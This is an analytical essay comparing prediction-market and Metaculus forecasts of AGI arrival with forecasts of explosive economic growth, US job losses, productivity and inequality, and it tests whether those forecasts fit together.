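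Another forecast from the same day is even less consistent with the AGI dates. Forecasters gave a median of 12% for the highest annual growth rate before 2100, and only a 30% chance that it would reach 30%. They also gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2055. If explosive growth has a 67% chance of following within 15 years of AGI, that implies at least a 34% chance of explosive growth by 2070, thirty years before the deadline. Interpolation puts the chance of AGI by 2085 at about 72%, which raises the minimum for 2100 to 48%.

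The 2127 date fits if we drop the assumption about timing, but the peak-growth forecast still doesn't, because the lower bound for 2100 is still 0.72 + 0.67 − 1, or 39%. The essay's conclusion that the forecasts "fit together decently well" was too strong on this point, unless the forecasters had very different kinds of AI in mind.

For later years, the same calculation needs the 83rd percentile of the AGI forecast. If the chance of explosive growth within 15 years of AGI is 60%, the probability of AGI has to reach 0.5/0.60, or 83%, before the AGI route alone takes the probability of explosive growth to 50%. The median growth date can then be no later than the 83rd percentile of the AGI forecast plus 15 years. Metaculus doesn't display that percentile and the saved copies stop at the 75th, so it has to come from a fitted curve.

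The October 2025 forecast, on Anthony's page, happens to have a convenient shape. Its quartiles were 3.0, 7.6 and 19.6 years away, so each was about 2.6 times as distant as the one before. The following curve passes through all three:

P(AGI within x years) = 1 / (1 + (7.6/x)^1.16)

The fitted curve puts the 83rd percentile 30 years away, in about 2056. It puts 2.6% of the probability after 2199, close to the 2.7% and 1.7% in the copies from December 2024 and February 2025, so the fit is reasonable at the far end too. The table uses similar curves for December 2024 and 2026.

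| Date of the AGI forecast | Chance of 30% growth within 15 years | AGI percentile needed | Date of that percentile | Latest permissible growth date | Actual growth date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 67% | 75th | 2090 | 2105 | 2127 |
| December 2024 | 59% | 85th | about 2056 (interpolated) | about 2071 | March 2051 |
| Late October 2025 | 60% (copy with 171 forecasters) | 83rd | about 2056 (interpolated) | about 2071 | January 2055 |
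| Undated, later in 2026 | 60% (copy with 171 forecasters) | 83rd | about 2042 (interpolated) | about 2057 | October 2059 (from February 2026) |

The late-2024 and late-2025 growth dates pass comfortably. They would also pass without interpolation, because in both rows the growth date is earlier than even the 75th percentile plus 15 years.

The last row combines forecasts from three different times. The AGI quartiles in Metaculus's undated question list were March 2028, November 2030 and October 2036, which move the limit up to about 2057. If the growth date is still October 2059, it falls about three years after that limit. The forecasts would be consistent if the chance of growth within 15 years had fallen back to 57%, its level in autumn 2024, because the limit would then be about 2062. Judging whether the 2026 forecasts are coherent requires a newer growth date and a newer figure for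 that chance.

Passing this test also means less as the chance approaches one half. Using the 51.7% average from autumn 2024 instead of the 60% median moves the October 2025 limit from about 2071 to about 2180.

### How much of the implied lag comes from doubt

Building a growth date from the other forecasts is a stricter check than testing whether the forecast growth date passes a limit. The calculation combines the AGI curve for late October 2025, the full spread of the stated lag from the same day, and the chance that explosive growth ever happens in a world with AGI. No Metaculus forecast gives this chance directly, but the forecast growth date implies a rough value. The calculation assumes that the lag is the same whether AGI comes early or late, and ignores the difference between 25% and 30% growth.

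If explosive growth is certain to come, its median date is about 2041, eight years after the AGI date. This gap is longer than the stated lag of 3.4 years because the distribution of lags is skewed. A quarter of the lags are longer than 13.7 years, while few of the negative ones bring growth forward by that much.

The median moves from 2041 to the actual date of January 2055 only if the chance that explosive growth ever comes falls to about 73%. We can check this number against Barnett's question. The stated-lag forecast gives about a 76% chance that growth comes within 15 years of AGI or before it. Multiplying 73% by 76% gives 56%, compared with the 60% that forecasters gave on Barnett's question.

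The agreement is partly luck, because the figure includes futures in which growth comes first. These count on Barnett's question only if the boom is still running when the AI arrives, which is reasonable to assume if the boom starts two years earlier but not if it starts forty years earlier. Excluding booms that start more than about 15 years before AGI lowers the figure to 48%, twelve points below the forecast.

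The reconstruction also comes fairly close to the quartiles of the growth forecast, even though nobody asked the three crowds to make their forecasts agree. It gives a 28% chance of explosive growth by December 2035, compared with 25% from forecasters on the Metaculus growth question. By 2123 it gives 68%, compared with their 75%. Some of that seven-point gap may come from futures in which explosive growth happens but AGI never arrives.

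On these figures, doubt that explosive growth will ever come accounts for about 13½ years of the implied 21½-year lag. The other eight come from delay, mostly the chance of a long wait. A cruder calculation, in which growth comes exactly 3.4 years after AGI or never, attributes 18 years to doubt and requires a 62% chance that growth follows. The split depends on how much weight one gives the long lags in a forecast by 65 people, but doubt is the larger part in both calculations.

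The crowd mostly expects explosive growth after AGI, giving it a 73% chance. The remaining 27% adds many years to the implied lag because the cumulative probability of explosive growth, capped at 73%, reaches 50% late and while rising slowly. This makes the lag sensitive to small changes in the cap. The implied lag rose from 21½ years in October 2025 to 26½ years in February 2026. If the AGI forecast kept roughly the same shape over that winter, a fall in the chance of growth from about 73% to 70% would have been enough to produce that increase.

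This reconstruction also helps with the conflict over Bryan Caplan's bet. It gives a 38% chance of explosive growth by the end of 2042, close to the 34% from a straight line through the growth question's quartiles. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* put the chance at 15%. The two lag questions therefore support the growth question's forecast, and the Caplan forecast is the one that doesn't fit. The 15% could still be right, but a forecaster who accepts it should also lower the chance of growth after AGI, lengthen the stated lag, or move the AGI date back.

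Doubt and delay explain the 72-year lag of February 2022 less fully. Given a 67% chance that growth would follow AGI, and a delay of 3.6 years if it did, the growth date should have been about 2094. Doubt that growth would follow would explain 35 years of the lag and delay about four, leaving 33 years unexplained. Even if every boom had taken the full 15 years to start, 22 years would remain unexplained. By late 2025 this unexplained gap had disappeared.

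## Metaculus forecasts of the economy five years after AGI

Questions about when growth will reach 30% don't cover futures in which AGI changes the economy by less than that. Other Metaculus questions do, because forecasters estimate growth, employment, inequality and other measures five years after AGI. On 26 October 2026, when the Metaculus question list showed a November 2030 date for AGI, the median forecasts were 7.41% for world growth and 39.7% for the US employment-to-population ratio. World growth would be about twice its usual pace, and the share of Americans with jobs would be about a third lower.

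### The focus week and the wording of the questions

The series opened on 22 July 2024 with a "focus week", an experiment in getting users to work on one topic together. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) lists 33 questions, to be answered on the assumption that AGI has not caused human extinction unless a question specifies otherwise. By the crowd's estimate this assumption excludes very little, because 168 forecasters gave extinction five years after AGI a 1% chance. The organiser put the chance of doom at around 60%, though with no five-year limit.

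In the announcement, *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the organiser advised readers to look at how forecasters reason about certain long-term questions before giving the predictions much weight, and asked for comments explaining the forecasts. By October 2026 the growth question had only three comments, the employment question four, and one of the two questions on output per person none. The organiser left Metaculus soon after the launch and thought this made a planned essay contest less likely. Readers therefore have to guess most of the reasoning from the forecasts themselves.

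The titles refer only to "AGI". The calculations below take this to mean the general AI system used for the AGI date, but some forecasters may have in mind the weaker system, which the crowd expected in September 2027, three years sooner. "Real average annual GDP growth" could also mean either the average over the five years since AGI or the annual rate once five years have passed. The two figures would differ greatly if growth were slow for four years and then rose sharply.

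All the economic questions close and resolve on 1 January 2036, so they can cover five full years after AGI only if it arrives by the end of 2030. The crowd gave that about a 50% chance in October 2026 and, by interpolation, about 37% a year earlier. If AGI comes later, Metaculus will have to extend the questions or cancel them. Forecasters who expect a cancellation have a reason to answer only for early AGI. There would be fewer robots and data centers in that case, which would lower the growth forecast.

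### How the forecasts have moved

| Five years after AGI | Earlier medians | Median, 26 October 2026 | Interquartile range | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World growth | 10.5% (September 2024), 9.45% (June 2025) | 7.41% | 3.38% to 11.6% | 35 |
| US employment-to-population ratio | 47.6% (December 2024), 37.5% (July 2025), 41.2% (late 2025) | 39.7% | 17.7% to 55.6% | 28 |
| World output per person, biological humans | $24,500 (September 2024), $28,300 (February 2025), $30,400 (August to October 2025) | $25,700 | $19,000 to $36,200 | 18 |
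| World output per person, counting digital humans | $28,000 (December 2024), $31,400 (February 2025) | $23,800 | $17,900 to $33,700 | 17 |
| US income inequality (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 49.7 (March 2025) | 48.7 | 39.8 to 58.7 | 29 |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | 6.82% (with 16 forecasters), then 4.67% (with 23) | 6.47% | 3.19% to 8.26% | 35 |

The median growth forecast fell by two points after June 2025, but the top half of the forecast changed more. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world’s real average annual* (2024) had an upper quartile of 23.3% on 25 June 2025, twice the later figure, while the lower quartile was already close to its present level. So forecasters became less confident in very fast growth but hardly changed their minds about the slow end. Over part of the same period, the forecast date for 30% growth also moved later, from October 2050 to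 October 2059. Both changes suggest more doubt about what AGI would do for growth, although very few people made these forecasts. Most of the fall in the growth median had happened by the time it reached 7.64%, when there was one more forecaster than in June.

The employment forecast is fragile in the same way. The median for Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the U.S.’s employment to population* (2024) was 47.6% with 16 forecasters. By 4 July 2025, the question had 23 forecasters and its median was ten points lower.

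The lower quartile of the growth forecast is 3.38% a year, roughly the average pace of the past century. The crowd therefore gives about a 25% chance that AGI will have made no visible difference to world growth after five years.

### A third fewer jobs and 43% more output

The US employment-to-population ratio was 59.3% in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). A fall to 39.7% would be a loss of 19.6 points, or 33% of employment, which at today's population is about 54 million of the country's 164 million jobs. The lowest ratio of the COVID-19 pandemic was 51.3%, according to will_aldred's *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 50% before 2027?* (2024). A forecaster quoted in *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expects employment to be roughly 11% lower by 2035, without assuming AGI.

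The quartiles span a wide range of outcomes. At the lower quartile, 17.7%, seven in ten of today's jobs would be gone, while at the upper quartile, 55.6%, only about one in sixteen would be.

Growth of 7.41% a year for five years raises output by 43%. If the US economy grew at the world rate and lost a third of its jobs over those five years, output per worker would have to grow by 16% a year, to 2.1 times its starting level. If the job losses began now and output grew by 3% a year until AGI, output per worker would have to grow by about 10% a year for nine years. US output per worker normally grows by 1% to 2% a year.

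A textbook production function gives a rough estimate of how much work machines would have to do. In it, output is proportional to K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is capital and L is all labor, human and machine. Ordinary growth of 3% a year would raise output by 16% in five years, so a 43% rise requires output 23% above that path. Total labor must then be 23% higher than it would otherwise have been if capital keeps pace with output, or 42% higher if capital stays on its old path. People would supply only 67% of the old amount, so machines would have to supply the equivalent of 56% to 75% of today's workforce, enough to replace the third who left and then do roughly as much work again.

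The two medians can thus both be right, but it is odd that the machines' effect would stop there. A developer can copy software that does an accountant's job, and the copies need only chips and power. If machines could replace a third of workers, one would expect firms to run many more of them and output to grow much faster than 7% a year.

Many of the 54 million might leave work by choice, since people who become rich enough may well stop working. But American output per person has nearly doubled since the mid-1980s, and the employment ratio is still around 60%. A 43% gain in five years wouldn't lead a third of the country's workers to quit unless much of the money reached people without jobs.

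Redistribution could support people who lose their jobs. Yet Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be universal basic income?* stood at only 25% on 26 July 2026, with 181 forecasters. Forecasters also gave a 1% chance that an AI company would by then have triggered a windfall clause, a promise to share extreme profits. The inequality forecast, a Gini index of 48.7, is more optimistic. Suppose the 20 in every 100 adults who lose their jobs had no income. If a share p of people has no income, the overall Gini index is p + (1 − p)G, where G is the index among everyone else and both indexes run from 0 to 1. An overall index of 48.7 would then require an index of about 36 among the other 80, which is more equal than the US is today on the usual measures. The inequality forecasters evidently expect the jobless to have some income, from the state, their families or their investments. But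 redistribution mainly explains how people would live without work, not why output would rise by 43% rather than 100%.

Weak demand could hold growth back for a year or two, because people who lose their wages buy less and firms don't build factories to make things people can't afford. That seems less likely over five years, because the owners of the machines would have enormous incomes to spend or invest, and governments could cut interest rates or send out cheques.

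Bottlenecks best explain the two forecasts. If AI takes over office work quickly but construction, care, permits and chip production remain slow, many people could lose their jobs while output is still limited by whatever machines can't yet speed up. There is little sign in the series, though, that forecasters see energy as the bottleneck. A November 2025 copy of *Five years after AGI, how happy will people be?* (will_aldred, 2024) also shows the energy forecast, with a median of 422,000 terawatt-hours a year from 28 forecasters, well over twice what the world uses now. If output grew at least as fast as energy use, as it has for decades, growth would have to average about 13% in the five years after AGI, well above the growth forecast. The forecasts may not conflict, however, because data centers could use so much power for each dollar of output that energy use grows faster than output.

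The combination of 7% growth and 40% employment may simply reflect disagreement among forecasters. The employment range is so wide that the median could fall between two groups, one expecting AGI to leave most jobs in place and the other expecting it to eliminate most of them. The first group might forecast 3% growth and the second 20%. Each group's forecasts would be consistent, but hardly anyone would expect both medians to come true.

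### Output per person

Output per person should follow from the growth forecast and the population forecast, whose median in October 2026 was 8.79 billion. If the world economy grew 3% a year until AGI in late 2030 and 7.41% a year for the next five years, world output would end up 61% higher than now and output per person about 52% higher.

Whether the crowd's dollar forecast fits its growth forecast depends on which kind of dollar forecasters meant. World output per person is now roughly $15,000 at market exchange rates and roughly $25,000 after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. A 52% rise would take these to about $23,000 and $38,000. The crowd's median of $25,700 is between the two. If forecasters meant market dollars, their median implies growth of about 10% a year after AGI, a little faster than the growth question's 7.41%. If they meant price-adjusted dollars, they expected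 almost no increase in nine years, which would contradict their growth forecast.

Changes in the forecasts are a better test because they don't depend on the units. Between September 2024 and autumn 2025, the growth forecast fell from 10.5% to below 8%, but the forecast for output per person rose from $24,500 to $30,400 when it should have fallen too. Over the next year, the forecast for output per person dropped by 15% while the growth forecast barely changed.

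Three forecasts from the same page in September 2024 don't match well either. Barnett's question, *What will be the real world GDP on the year AGI is deployed*, had a median of $165.5 trillion from 52 forecasters. Growth of 10.5% a year for five years would raise that to $273 trillion, or about $31,000 for each of 8.8 billion people. The page's forecast for output per person was $24,500. The questions may not use the same dollars, but if they do, that forecast was about a fifth too low to match the others.

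A clearer mistake concerns digital humans, meaning people who exist as software. Counting them adds to the number of people who share the output, so output per person can only stay the same or fall. But in February 2025, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be world GDP per capita* (2024), which included digital humans, had a median of $31,400, higher than the $28,300 on the Metaculus question that left them out. The two questions had 14 and 15 forecasters, so a single newcomer could have caused the reversal. The order was right by October 2026, though the 7% gap was still large for a crowd that gave mind uploading a 4.5% chance of having happened by then.

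At the forecast poverty rate of 6.47%, almost 570 million people would be left in extreme poverty even though world output had grown by 61%.

### A 25% year and an 11.6% average

The stated lag seems to conflict with all of this. Forecasters on that question put the first year of 25% growth about three or four years after AGI, yet forecasters in the later series gave only a one-in-four chance that growth five years after AGI would exceed 11.6%. Much of the conflict arises because the first figure is a peak and the second is an average. If the economy grows by 3% in the other years, the five-year average depends on the number of fast years as follows.

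| Years of 25% growth out of five | Average annual growth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 11.3% |
| 3 | 15.7% |
| 5 | 25.0% |

A single year of 25% growth is therefore compatible with the median growth forecast, and two such years leave the average just below the upper quartile. For the average to exceed 11.6%, a boom has to start within about three years of AGI and continue.

The stated lag also assumes that the 25% year happens, whereas the growth forecast includes futures in which it never does. The February 2026 forecast of the growth date implied about a 70% chance that explosive growth would ever come in a world with AGI. The stated-lag forecast from the same day gives a 45% chance that the 25% year comes no later than three years after AGI. About 11 points of that come from booms more than 15 years before AGI, which are probably an artefact of broad curves. Subtracting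 those points and multiplying the rest by 70% leaves a 24% chance of a boom early enough to push the average above 11.6%, compared with 25% in the October 2026 growth forecast.

The match is this close partly by luck, since it assumes that every boom lasts, and the two forecasts are eight months apart. It also assumes that "average annual growth" covers all five years. If the phrase instead means the growth rate in the fifth year, any lasting boom that has started by then counts. The stated lag then implies about a 29% chance of growth of at least 25%, while the later series puts the chance of growth above even 11.6% at less than 25%. On that reading the forecasts conflict, and the conflict is recent, because the upper quartile was still 23.3% in June 2025.

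The wording of the lag question may have encouraged its forecasters to imagine a more powerful technology than the AGI criteria require. The user who wrote it, nostramus, begins with the researcher Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that would speed up world economic growth tenfold, to between 20% and 30% a year, if people used it everywhere it was profitable.

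## Metaculus forecasts of US jobs and productivity to 2035

Metaculus's labor forecasts for 2035 are easier to compare with ordinary economic projections than forecasts for "five years after AGI," which have no calendar date. In late October 2026, the crowd's median forecast for AGI was November 2030, which implies an even chance that AGI will arrive at least five years before the end of 2035. Anyone who accepts that forecast and thinks AGI could well eliminate a third of American jobs within five years should see a substantial chance of enormous job losses by 2035.

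### The Labor Automation Forecasting Hub

Metaculus launched the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub in April 2026 with Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation. Its figures come from a 93-question tournament that anyone can enter. Of the $35,000 in prizes, $5,000 is for good comments and $10,000 is for accuracy on questions that close by the end of 2030. Metaculus will award the other $20,000, for longer-term questions, in 2036.

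Five paid professional forecasters also take part. Metaculus recruits its professionals from the site's best scorers, who must have forecast at least 75 questions with known outcomes. They must explain their forecasts on the Hub, and their answers go into the same recency-weighted median as everyone else's. The Hub will settle its questions about fifteen occupations, from nurses to software developers, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey of employment and wages.

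The forecasts assume that the world population stays broadly stable, which excludes human extinction. Most of the "five years after AGI" questions also exclude it, so different treatment of extinction can't explain a conflict between the two sets.

### The forecasts for 2035

Metaculus data from 18 October 2026 show a weaker labor market in 2035, but not a transformed one.

| US measure in 2035 | Median | Interquartile range | Forecasters |
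|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, change from 2025 | −3.3% | −12.8% to +3.5% | 53 |
| Labor productivity, change from 2025 | +29.3% | +20.2% to +41.0% | 36 |
| Long-term unemployment rate | 4.2% | 2.6% to 6.9% | 43 |
| Labor share of national income | 54.9% | 50.7% to 58.9% | 45 |
| Unemployment rate of new graduates | 11.8% | 9.2% to 14.8% | 48 |
| Average weekly hours | 36.5 | 32.5 to 38.8 | 41 |

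Some of these changes would be serious. Long-term unemployment of 4.2% would be close to its 2010 peak, after the financial crisis, and unemployment among new graduates would be about double its present rate. Workers' share of national income would fall by roughly seven percentage points.

Metaculus forecasters expect US labor productivity to rise 29.3% over ten years, or 2.6% a year. That is faster than the 1.6% a year in the baseline projection they cite on *US labor productivity change vs 2025?*, but slightly slower than US productivity growth during the internet boom around 2000.

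Taken at face value, the medians also imply that productivity growth would slow just as AGI arrived, which is odd. The median for 2030 is a rise of 15.3%, or 2.9% a year, which leaves only 2.3% a year for 2030 to 2035. The two years have different numbers of forecasters, and the growth between two medians needn't match any single person's forecast, but there is no sign of a surge after 2030.

Multiplying the medians for employment, weekly hours and productivity gives a rough forecast of output. If productivity means output per hour, as in the official statistics, the US economy would be about 19% larger in 2035 than in 2025. That is 1.8% growth a year, a little below the average so far this century.

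### AGI by 2030 and employment in 2035

Forecasters on the AGI question give a 50% chance of AGI by November 2030. Forecasters on the employment question give a 50% chance that the US employment-to-population ratio will be 39.7% or lower five years after AGI. If AGI's effect on jobs doesn't depend on when it arrives, and the lost jobs don't come back, the chance of a ratio that low by late 2035 should be at least 25%.

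The Hub forecasts the number of people with jobs instead of the employment ratio. In November 2025, 62.5% of American adults were in the labor force (*Question 4 for 2026*, 2025, from the US economy blog Calculated Risk), and 4.6% of those were unemployed (*Question 3 for 2026*, 2026, from the same blog), so the employment ratio was 59.6%. If the adult population stayed the same size, a fall to 39.7% would cut the number of people with jobs by 33%.

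Population growth would reduce the loss of jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by about 3% in the decade to 2034 while labor force participation falls to 61.1%. These figures imply that the adult population will grow by about 5½%. With that growth, an employment-to-population ratio of 39.7% would mean 30% fewer jobs than in 2025.

The same conversion works for the quartiles of the ratio forecast. Each loss in the table is a range, from the figure with population growth to the figure without it. The last column gives the probability derived from the Hub's quartiles. For the two larger losses, this probability depends on the shape of the curve below the lower quartile.

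| Employment ratio five years after AGI | Chance of that or lower, given AGI | Loss of jobs since 2025 | Minimum chance by late 2035 | Chance in the Hub forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.6% | 75% | 2% to 7% | 37.5% | 41% to 56% |
| 39.7% | 50% | 30% to 33% | 25% | roughly 2% to 11% |
| 17.7% | 25% | 69% to 70% | 12.5% | under 5% |

The Hub forecast passes easily for small job losses but fails for large ones. Its 25th percentile is a 12.8% loss, and it would need to be at least 30% to pass. A bell curve through the median and lower quartile gives a 2% or 3% chance of losing at least 30% of jobs, and even a curve with very heavy tails gives only 11%.

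Quartiles alone can't rule out a second cluster of forecasts around a loss of 40%, so the true figure could be anywhere below 25%. The occupational forecasts make such a cluster unlikely. If employment had a 25% chance of falling by 30%, the lower quartiles for individual occupations should average near −30%. They average −18%, and only financial specialists and software developers have lower quartiles below −30%. For registered nurses, the lower quartile is a gain of 1%.

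The Hub's forecasters are a separate group and may expect AGI later than the AGI crowd does, but the disagreement would have to be very large. If the Hub's forecasters give a 5% chance of losing 30% of jobs and accept the 50% chance of such a loss after AGI, they can give AGI at most a 10% chance of arriving by November 2030. Even in October 2025, when the AGI crowd's forecast date was June 2033, that crowd gave AGI a 38% chance of arriving by November 2030, which would put the minimum in the table at 19%.

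Or they may think that early AGI would reduce employment less than late AGI. Without any assumption about timing, the minimum chance of losing 30% of jobs is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1, or zero, so this belief could remove the contradiction entirely. But the belief would have to be extreme. To get 5% for 2035, they would have to give AGI before November 2030 a 10% chance of pushing the employment ratio down to 39.7%, and AGI after that date about a 90% chance. Metaculus's 2036 closing date for the employment question makes this even harder to accept, because it already encourages people to answer with early AGI in mind.

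Jobs could also recover. If AGI arrived in early 2028, the next five years would end in early 2033, leaving nearly three years for people to find new work. If employment recovered by 2035 in half of the futures where AGI arrived before March 2028 and jobs collapsed, the minimum chance of a 30% loss would drop from 25% to 19%, still far above what the Hub's quartiles suggest. AI would presumably keep improving after 2033, which makes further losses at least as likely as a recovery.

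If people on the employment question were thinking of the weaker AI system, the conflict would be worse, because that system is forecast to arrive earlier, which leaves more time for job losses before 2035.

Two features of the tournament may hold down the extreme forecasts. Based on the Hub's measures of spread, the answer scale for 2035 is 60 percentage points wide. If it is centred on zero, its lower end is a 30% loss, and people rarely put much probability at the edge of a slider. The prizes may also have a small effect, since a share of $20,000 in 2036 gives forecasters little reason to think hard about a world where AI has taken most jobs.

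The productivity forecast comes closer than the employment forecast to fitting the AGI date. That date and the 7.41% median for world growth after AGI imply at least a 25% chance of growth that fast in the five years to late 2035. In that case, if US growth stayed about one point below the world's, as usual, and total hours worked didn't rise, US productivity in 2035 would be about 47% above its 2025 level. The Hub's upper quartile is 41%, and a gap that small could easily arise because different people made the forecasts. But if a third of jobs also disappeared, productivity would have to rise much more than 47%, so the small gap in productivity doesn't make the employment forecast fit the AGI date.

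### Changes between June and October 2026

Between 20 June and 26 October 2026, the forecast date for AGI moved from February 2033 to November 2030. Metaculus data from 5 June can show whether the labor forecasts moved with it.

| Forecast for 2035 | 5 June 2026 | 18 October 2026 | In line with earlier AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, change from 2025 | −2.0% | −3.3% | yes |
| Labor productivity, change from 2025 | +25.1% | +29.3% | yes |
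| Labor share of national income | 57.1% | 54.9% | yes |
| Unemployment rate of new graduates | 11.6% | 11.8% | barely |
| Long-term unemployment rate | 4.8% | 4.2% | no |
| Average weekly hours | 35.5 | 36.5 | no |

The fall in forecast long-term unemployment is the clearest mismatch, since AGI arriving more than two years sooner should mean more long-term unemployment in 2035. Discouraged workers, whom forecasters mention on Metaculus' *What will the US long-term unemployment rate be in the following years?*, may explain some of it, because unemployment and employment could fall together if more people gave up looking for work. New forecasters probably explain more. Between June and October, the number of forecasters on the question rose from 29 to 43, and the upper quartile of the forecasts fell from 8.2% to 6.9%.

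The median employment forecast fell by 1.3 points, a plausible amount given the change in the AGI forecast. If the June AGI forecast had the same shape as the one from October 2025, it gave AGI about a 38% chance of arriving by November 2030. The rise to 50% should have added about six percentage points to the chance of losing a third of jobs by 2035. Adding that much probability to the low end of the June employment forecast would lower its median by one to two points.

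This could still be a coincidence. In April, when the Hub opened, forecasters expected employment to fall by about 3%, and by October the forecast had returned to that level. The employment forecast rose by a percentage point in the spring, although the AGI date hardly moved between February and June. The 2035 employment question also gained 16 forecasters between June and October, on top of the 37 it already had. The forecasts moved so little and the crowd changed so quickly that the June-to-October comparison doesn't show whether anyone revised a jobs forecast because of AGI.

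### Employment if AI progress stalls

Metaculus also asks how employment would change if AI benchmark scores stopped improving, leaving AI at roughly its 2026 level. In that case, the median of 40 forecasters was a 0.8% loss by 2035, with an interquartile range of −6.5% to +4.3%. The main forecast was a 3.3% loss, so further AI progress accounts for about 2.5 points, or three quarters, of the forecast decline.

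The share that depends on further AI progress is smaller when the forecast is compared with official projected growth instead of no change. The main forecast is 6.4 points below the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected gain of 3.1%. About two fifths of that gap depends on further AI progress, and the other 3.9 points remain even if AI stalls.

Part of the remainder probably comes from existing AI. Forecasters on Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be* point out that even if AI capabilities stall, today's best models could be much cheaper to run in a few years. They also mention economic crashes, an ageing population and low immigration, none of which needs AI. The official baseline may be too optimistic as well. In July 2026, *Labor force participation falls to 61.5%, the lowest in 50 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the participation rate was one point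 lower than in November 2025. More than two thirds of the decline the government had projected for 2034 had already happened.

By interpolation, the October AGI forecast gives about a 68% chance of AGI by the start of 2035. Yet in the benchmark forecast, ruling out all further progress changes the median for employment by only 2½ points. The lower quartile changes more, from −12.8% to −6.5%, so forecasters connect the worst outcomes with better AI, but they expect those outcomes to be far milder and far less likely than the AGI forecasts require.

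For 2030, the gap between the two medians almost disappears, with losses of 0.7% in the main forecast and 0.5% if AI stalls, a difference too small to be meaningful. On another Hub question, which assumes positive economic growth, forecasters expected a loss of 1.4% by 2030. Ruling out recessions should raise expected employment, so differences between the crowds answering each question must shift the forecasts by at least half a point or so. Metaculus plans to compare the conditional forecasts using only its professionals, which would remove that problem.

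### Why the professionals expect slow displacement

The professionals don't base their forecasts of modest job losses on doubts about AI itself. One of them, Patrick Molgaard, whom Metaculus quotes on the pace of displacement, points to the people who developed and printed photographs. Digital cameras had made their work almost obsolete, but employment in the occupation still took from 2010 to 2015 to fall by half. In the longer version on the Hub, Molgaard expects new companies built around AI to need several years to push out the old ones. Molgaard also expects that many jobs, including some that people now consider easy to automate, contain a long tail of tasks that AI will be slow to learn.

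The photographic example gives a useful upper limit on how fast jobs might disappear. If every job that AGI could do disappeared at that pace, half of those jobs would be gone after five years. To eliminate a third of all jobs in that time, AGI would have to make two thirds of all jobs obsolete at once. That is possible for a system that can do most office and physical work, but it is a lot to expect from a laboratory demonstration with a model car. The example may overstate the speed, because the decline was already well under way by 2010, when digital cameras had been outselling film cameras for years.

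Another professional offers an argument known as the O-ring theory, after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If every step of a job has to go right, a human who does the one step AI can't do is still essential, however many other steps AI takes over. Cheaper services can also increase demand for them, and new occupations may appear. The forecaster expects these forces to protect jobs until 2030, but expects AI to have improved too much by 2035 for them to be enough. The forecaster is very uncertain about 2035, though, partly because a public backlash could slow AI down.

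The professionals disagree about how large the job losses will be. Ľuboš Saloky, who expects AI to save labor and enrich the owners of capital, forecasts that employment will fall by about 11% by 2035, counting discouraged workers. That is more than three times the Hub's median but only about a third of the loss that the AGI questions imply.

If these reasons for slow displacement are right, the 39.7% ratio is much too low for early AGI. Obstacles such as slow-moving companies and unfinished tasks would remain after a laboratory announces that a system has passed its tests. A forecaster could then keep both the AGI date and the mild 2035 forecast, but would have to reject the idea that a third of jobs will disappear within five years of AGI.

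### Older forecasts of labor force participation

In February 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of 2224 for US labor force participation to fall below 10%, and a 41% chance that it wouldn't happen by 2300. The platform's AGI date was then 2055, which implied a lag of 169 years between AGI and the fall in participation.

The Metaculus essay on AGI and the economy defends this with comparative advantage. Even if AI could do every job better than a person, the number of AI workers would be limited, and their owners would use them where they earned the most. People could still find paid work in whatever was left, such as the author's example of entertaining each other through holograms. The author also concedes that forecasters may not have reconciled their answers. Comparative advantage explains why people might still have work, but it doesn't guarantee good wages. If copying an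 AI worker costs almost nothing, the work left for people might pay too little to live on.

By 4 June 2026, the date on Metaculus' *When will the US labor force participation rate fall below 10%?* was March 2072, with an interquartile range of August 2043 to 2197. The implied lag had shrunk to 39 years. As with 30% growth, the date moved much further than the AGI date, by 152 years compared with 22. When a probability rises slowly over time, small changes in the forecast can move the date a lot, but the forecasters evidently didn't ignore progress in AI. The long remaining lag isn't evidence that they expect AGI to leave jobs unaffected, because 10% is a very low threshold and even a few hours of paid work a week count as participation.

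The forecast for a less extreme question, about labor force participation in January 2035, fits the AGI date much better than the Hub's forecast does. Metaculus' *US Labor Force Participation Rate 2035* had a median of 50.1% in June 2026, with an interquartile range of 38.9% to 58.8%. At 5% unemployment, the median would mean 16% to 20% fewer jobs than in 2025, depending on population growth. The lower quartile would mean 35% to 38% fewer, so these forecasters give about a 25% chance of losing more than a third of jobs. Only nine people have made forecasts, and the median has moved up and down as they joined. It was 52.9% with seven forecasters in a March 2025 copy of Metaculus' *What will be the labor force participation rate* (2022), and 55.6% with eight that July.

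## Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket prices on AGI, growth and unemployment

Market prices for AGI and for economic change should be more consistent with each other than Metaculus medians are, provided enough people trade, because traders can profit from inconsistent prices. Comparing the two kinds of price only works within one platform. In December 2025, Manifold traders gave US unemployment a 36% chance of passing 6% in 2026. Two months later, Kalshi traders gave it a 17% chance, according to *AI Employment Futures* (2026), a scenario tool that collects market prices. A ratio of prices from the two sites would mostly reflect differences between their users.

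### Explosive growth and AGI on Manifold

Matthew Barnett, who wrote some of the Metaculus growth questions, also created a series of play-money markets on explosive growth. Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* has a 2035 deadline, and other markets in the series use the same rules with different deadlines. Another user's series has markets on AGI arriving before each year up to 2048, and Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2036?* lists all their prices. To count as AGI, a system must be able to "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can", and someone must announce it publicly. The rules don't list specific tests.

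Dividing the growth price by the AGI price for the same deadline gives an upper limit on the chance of growth given AGI:

P(growth by t | AGI by t) ≤ P(growth by t) / P(AGI by t)

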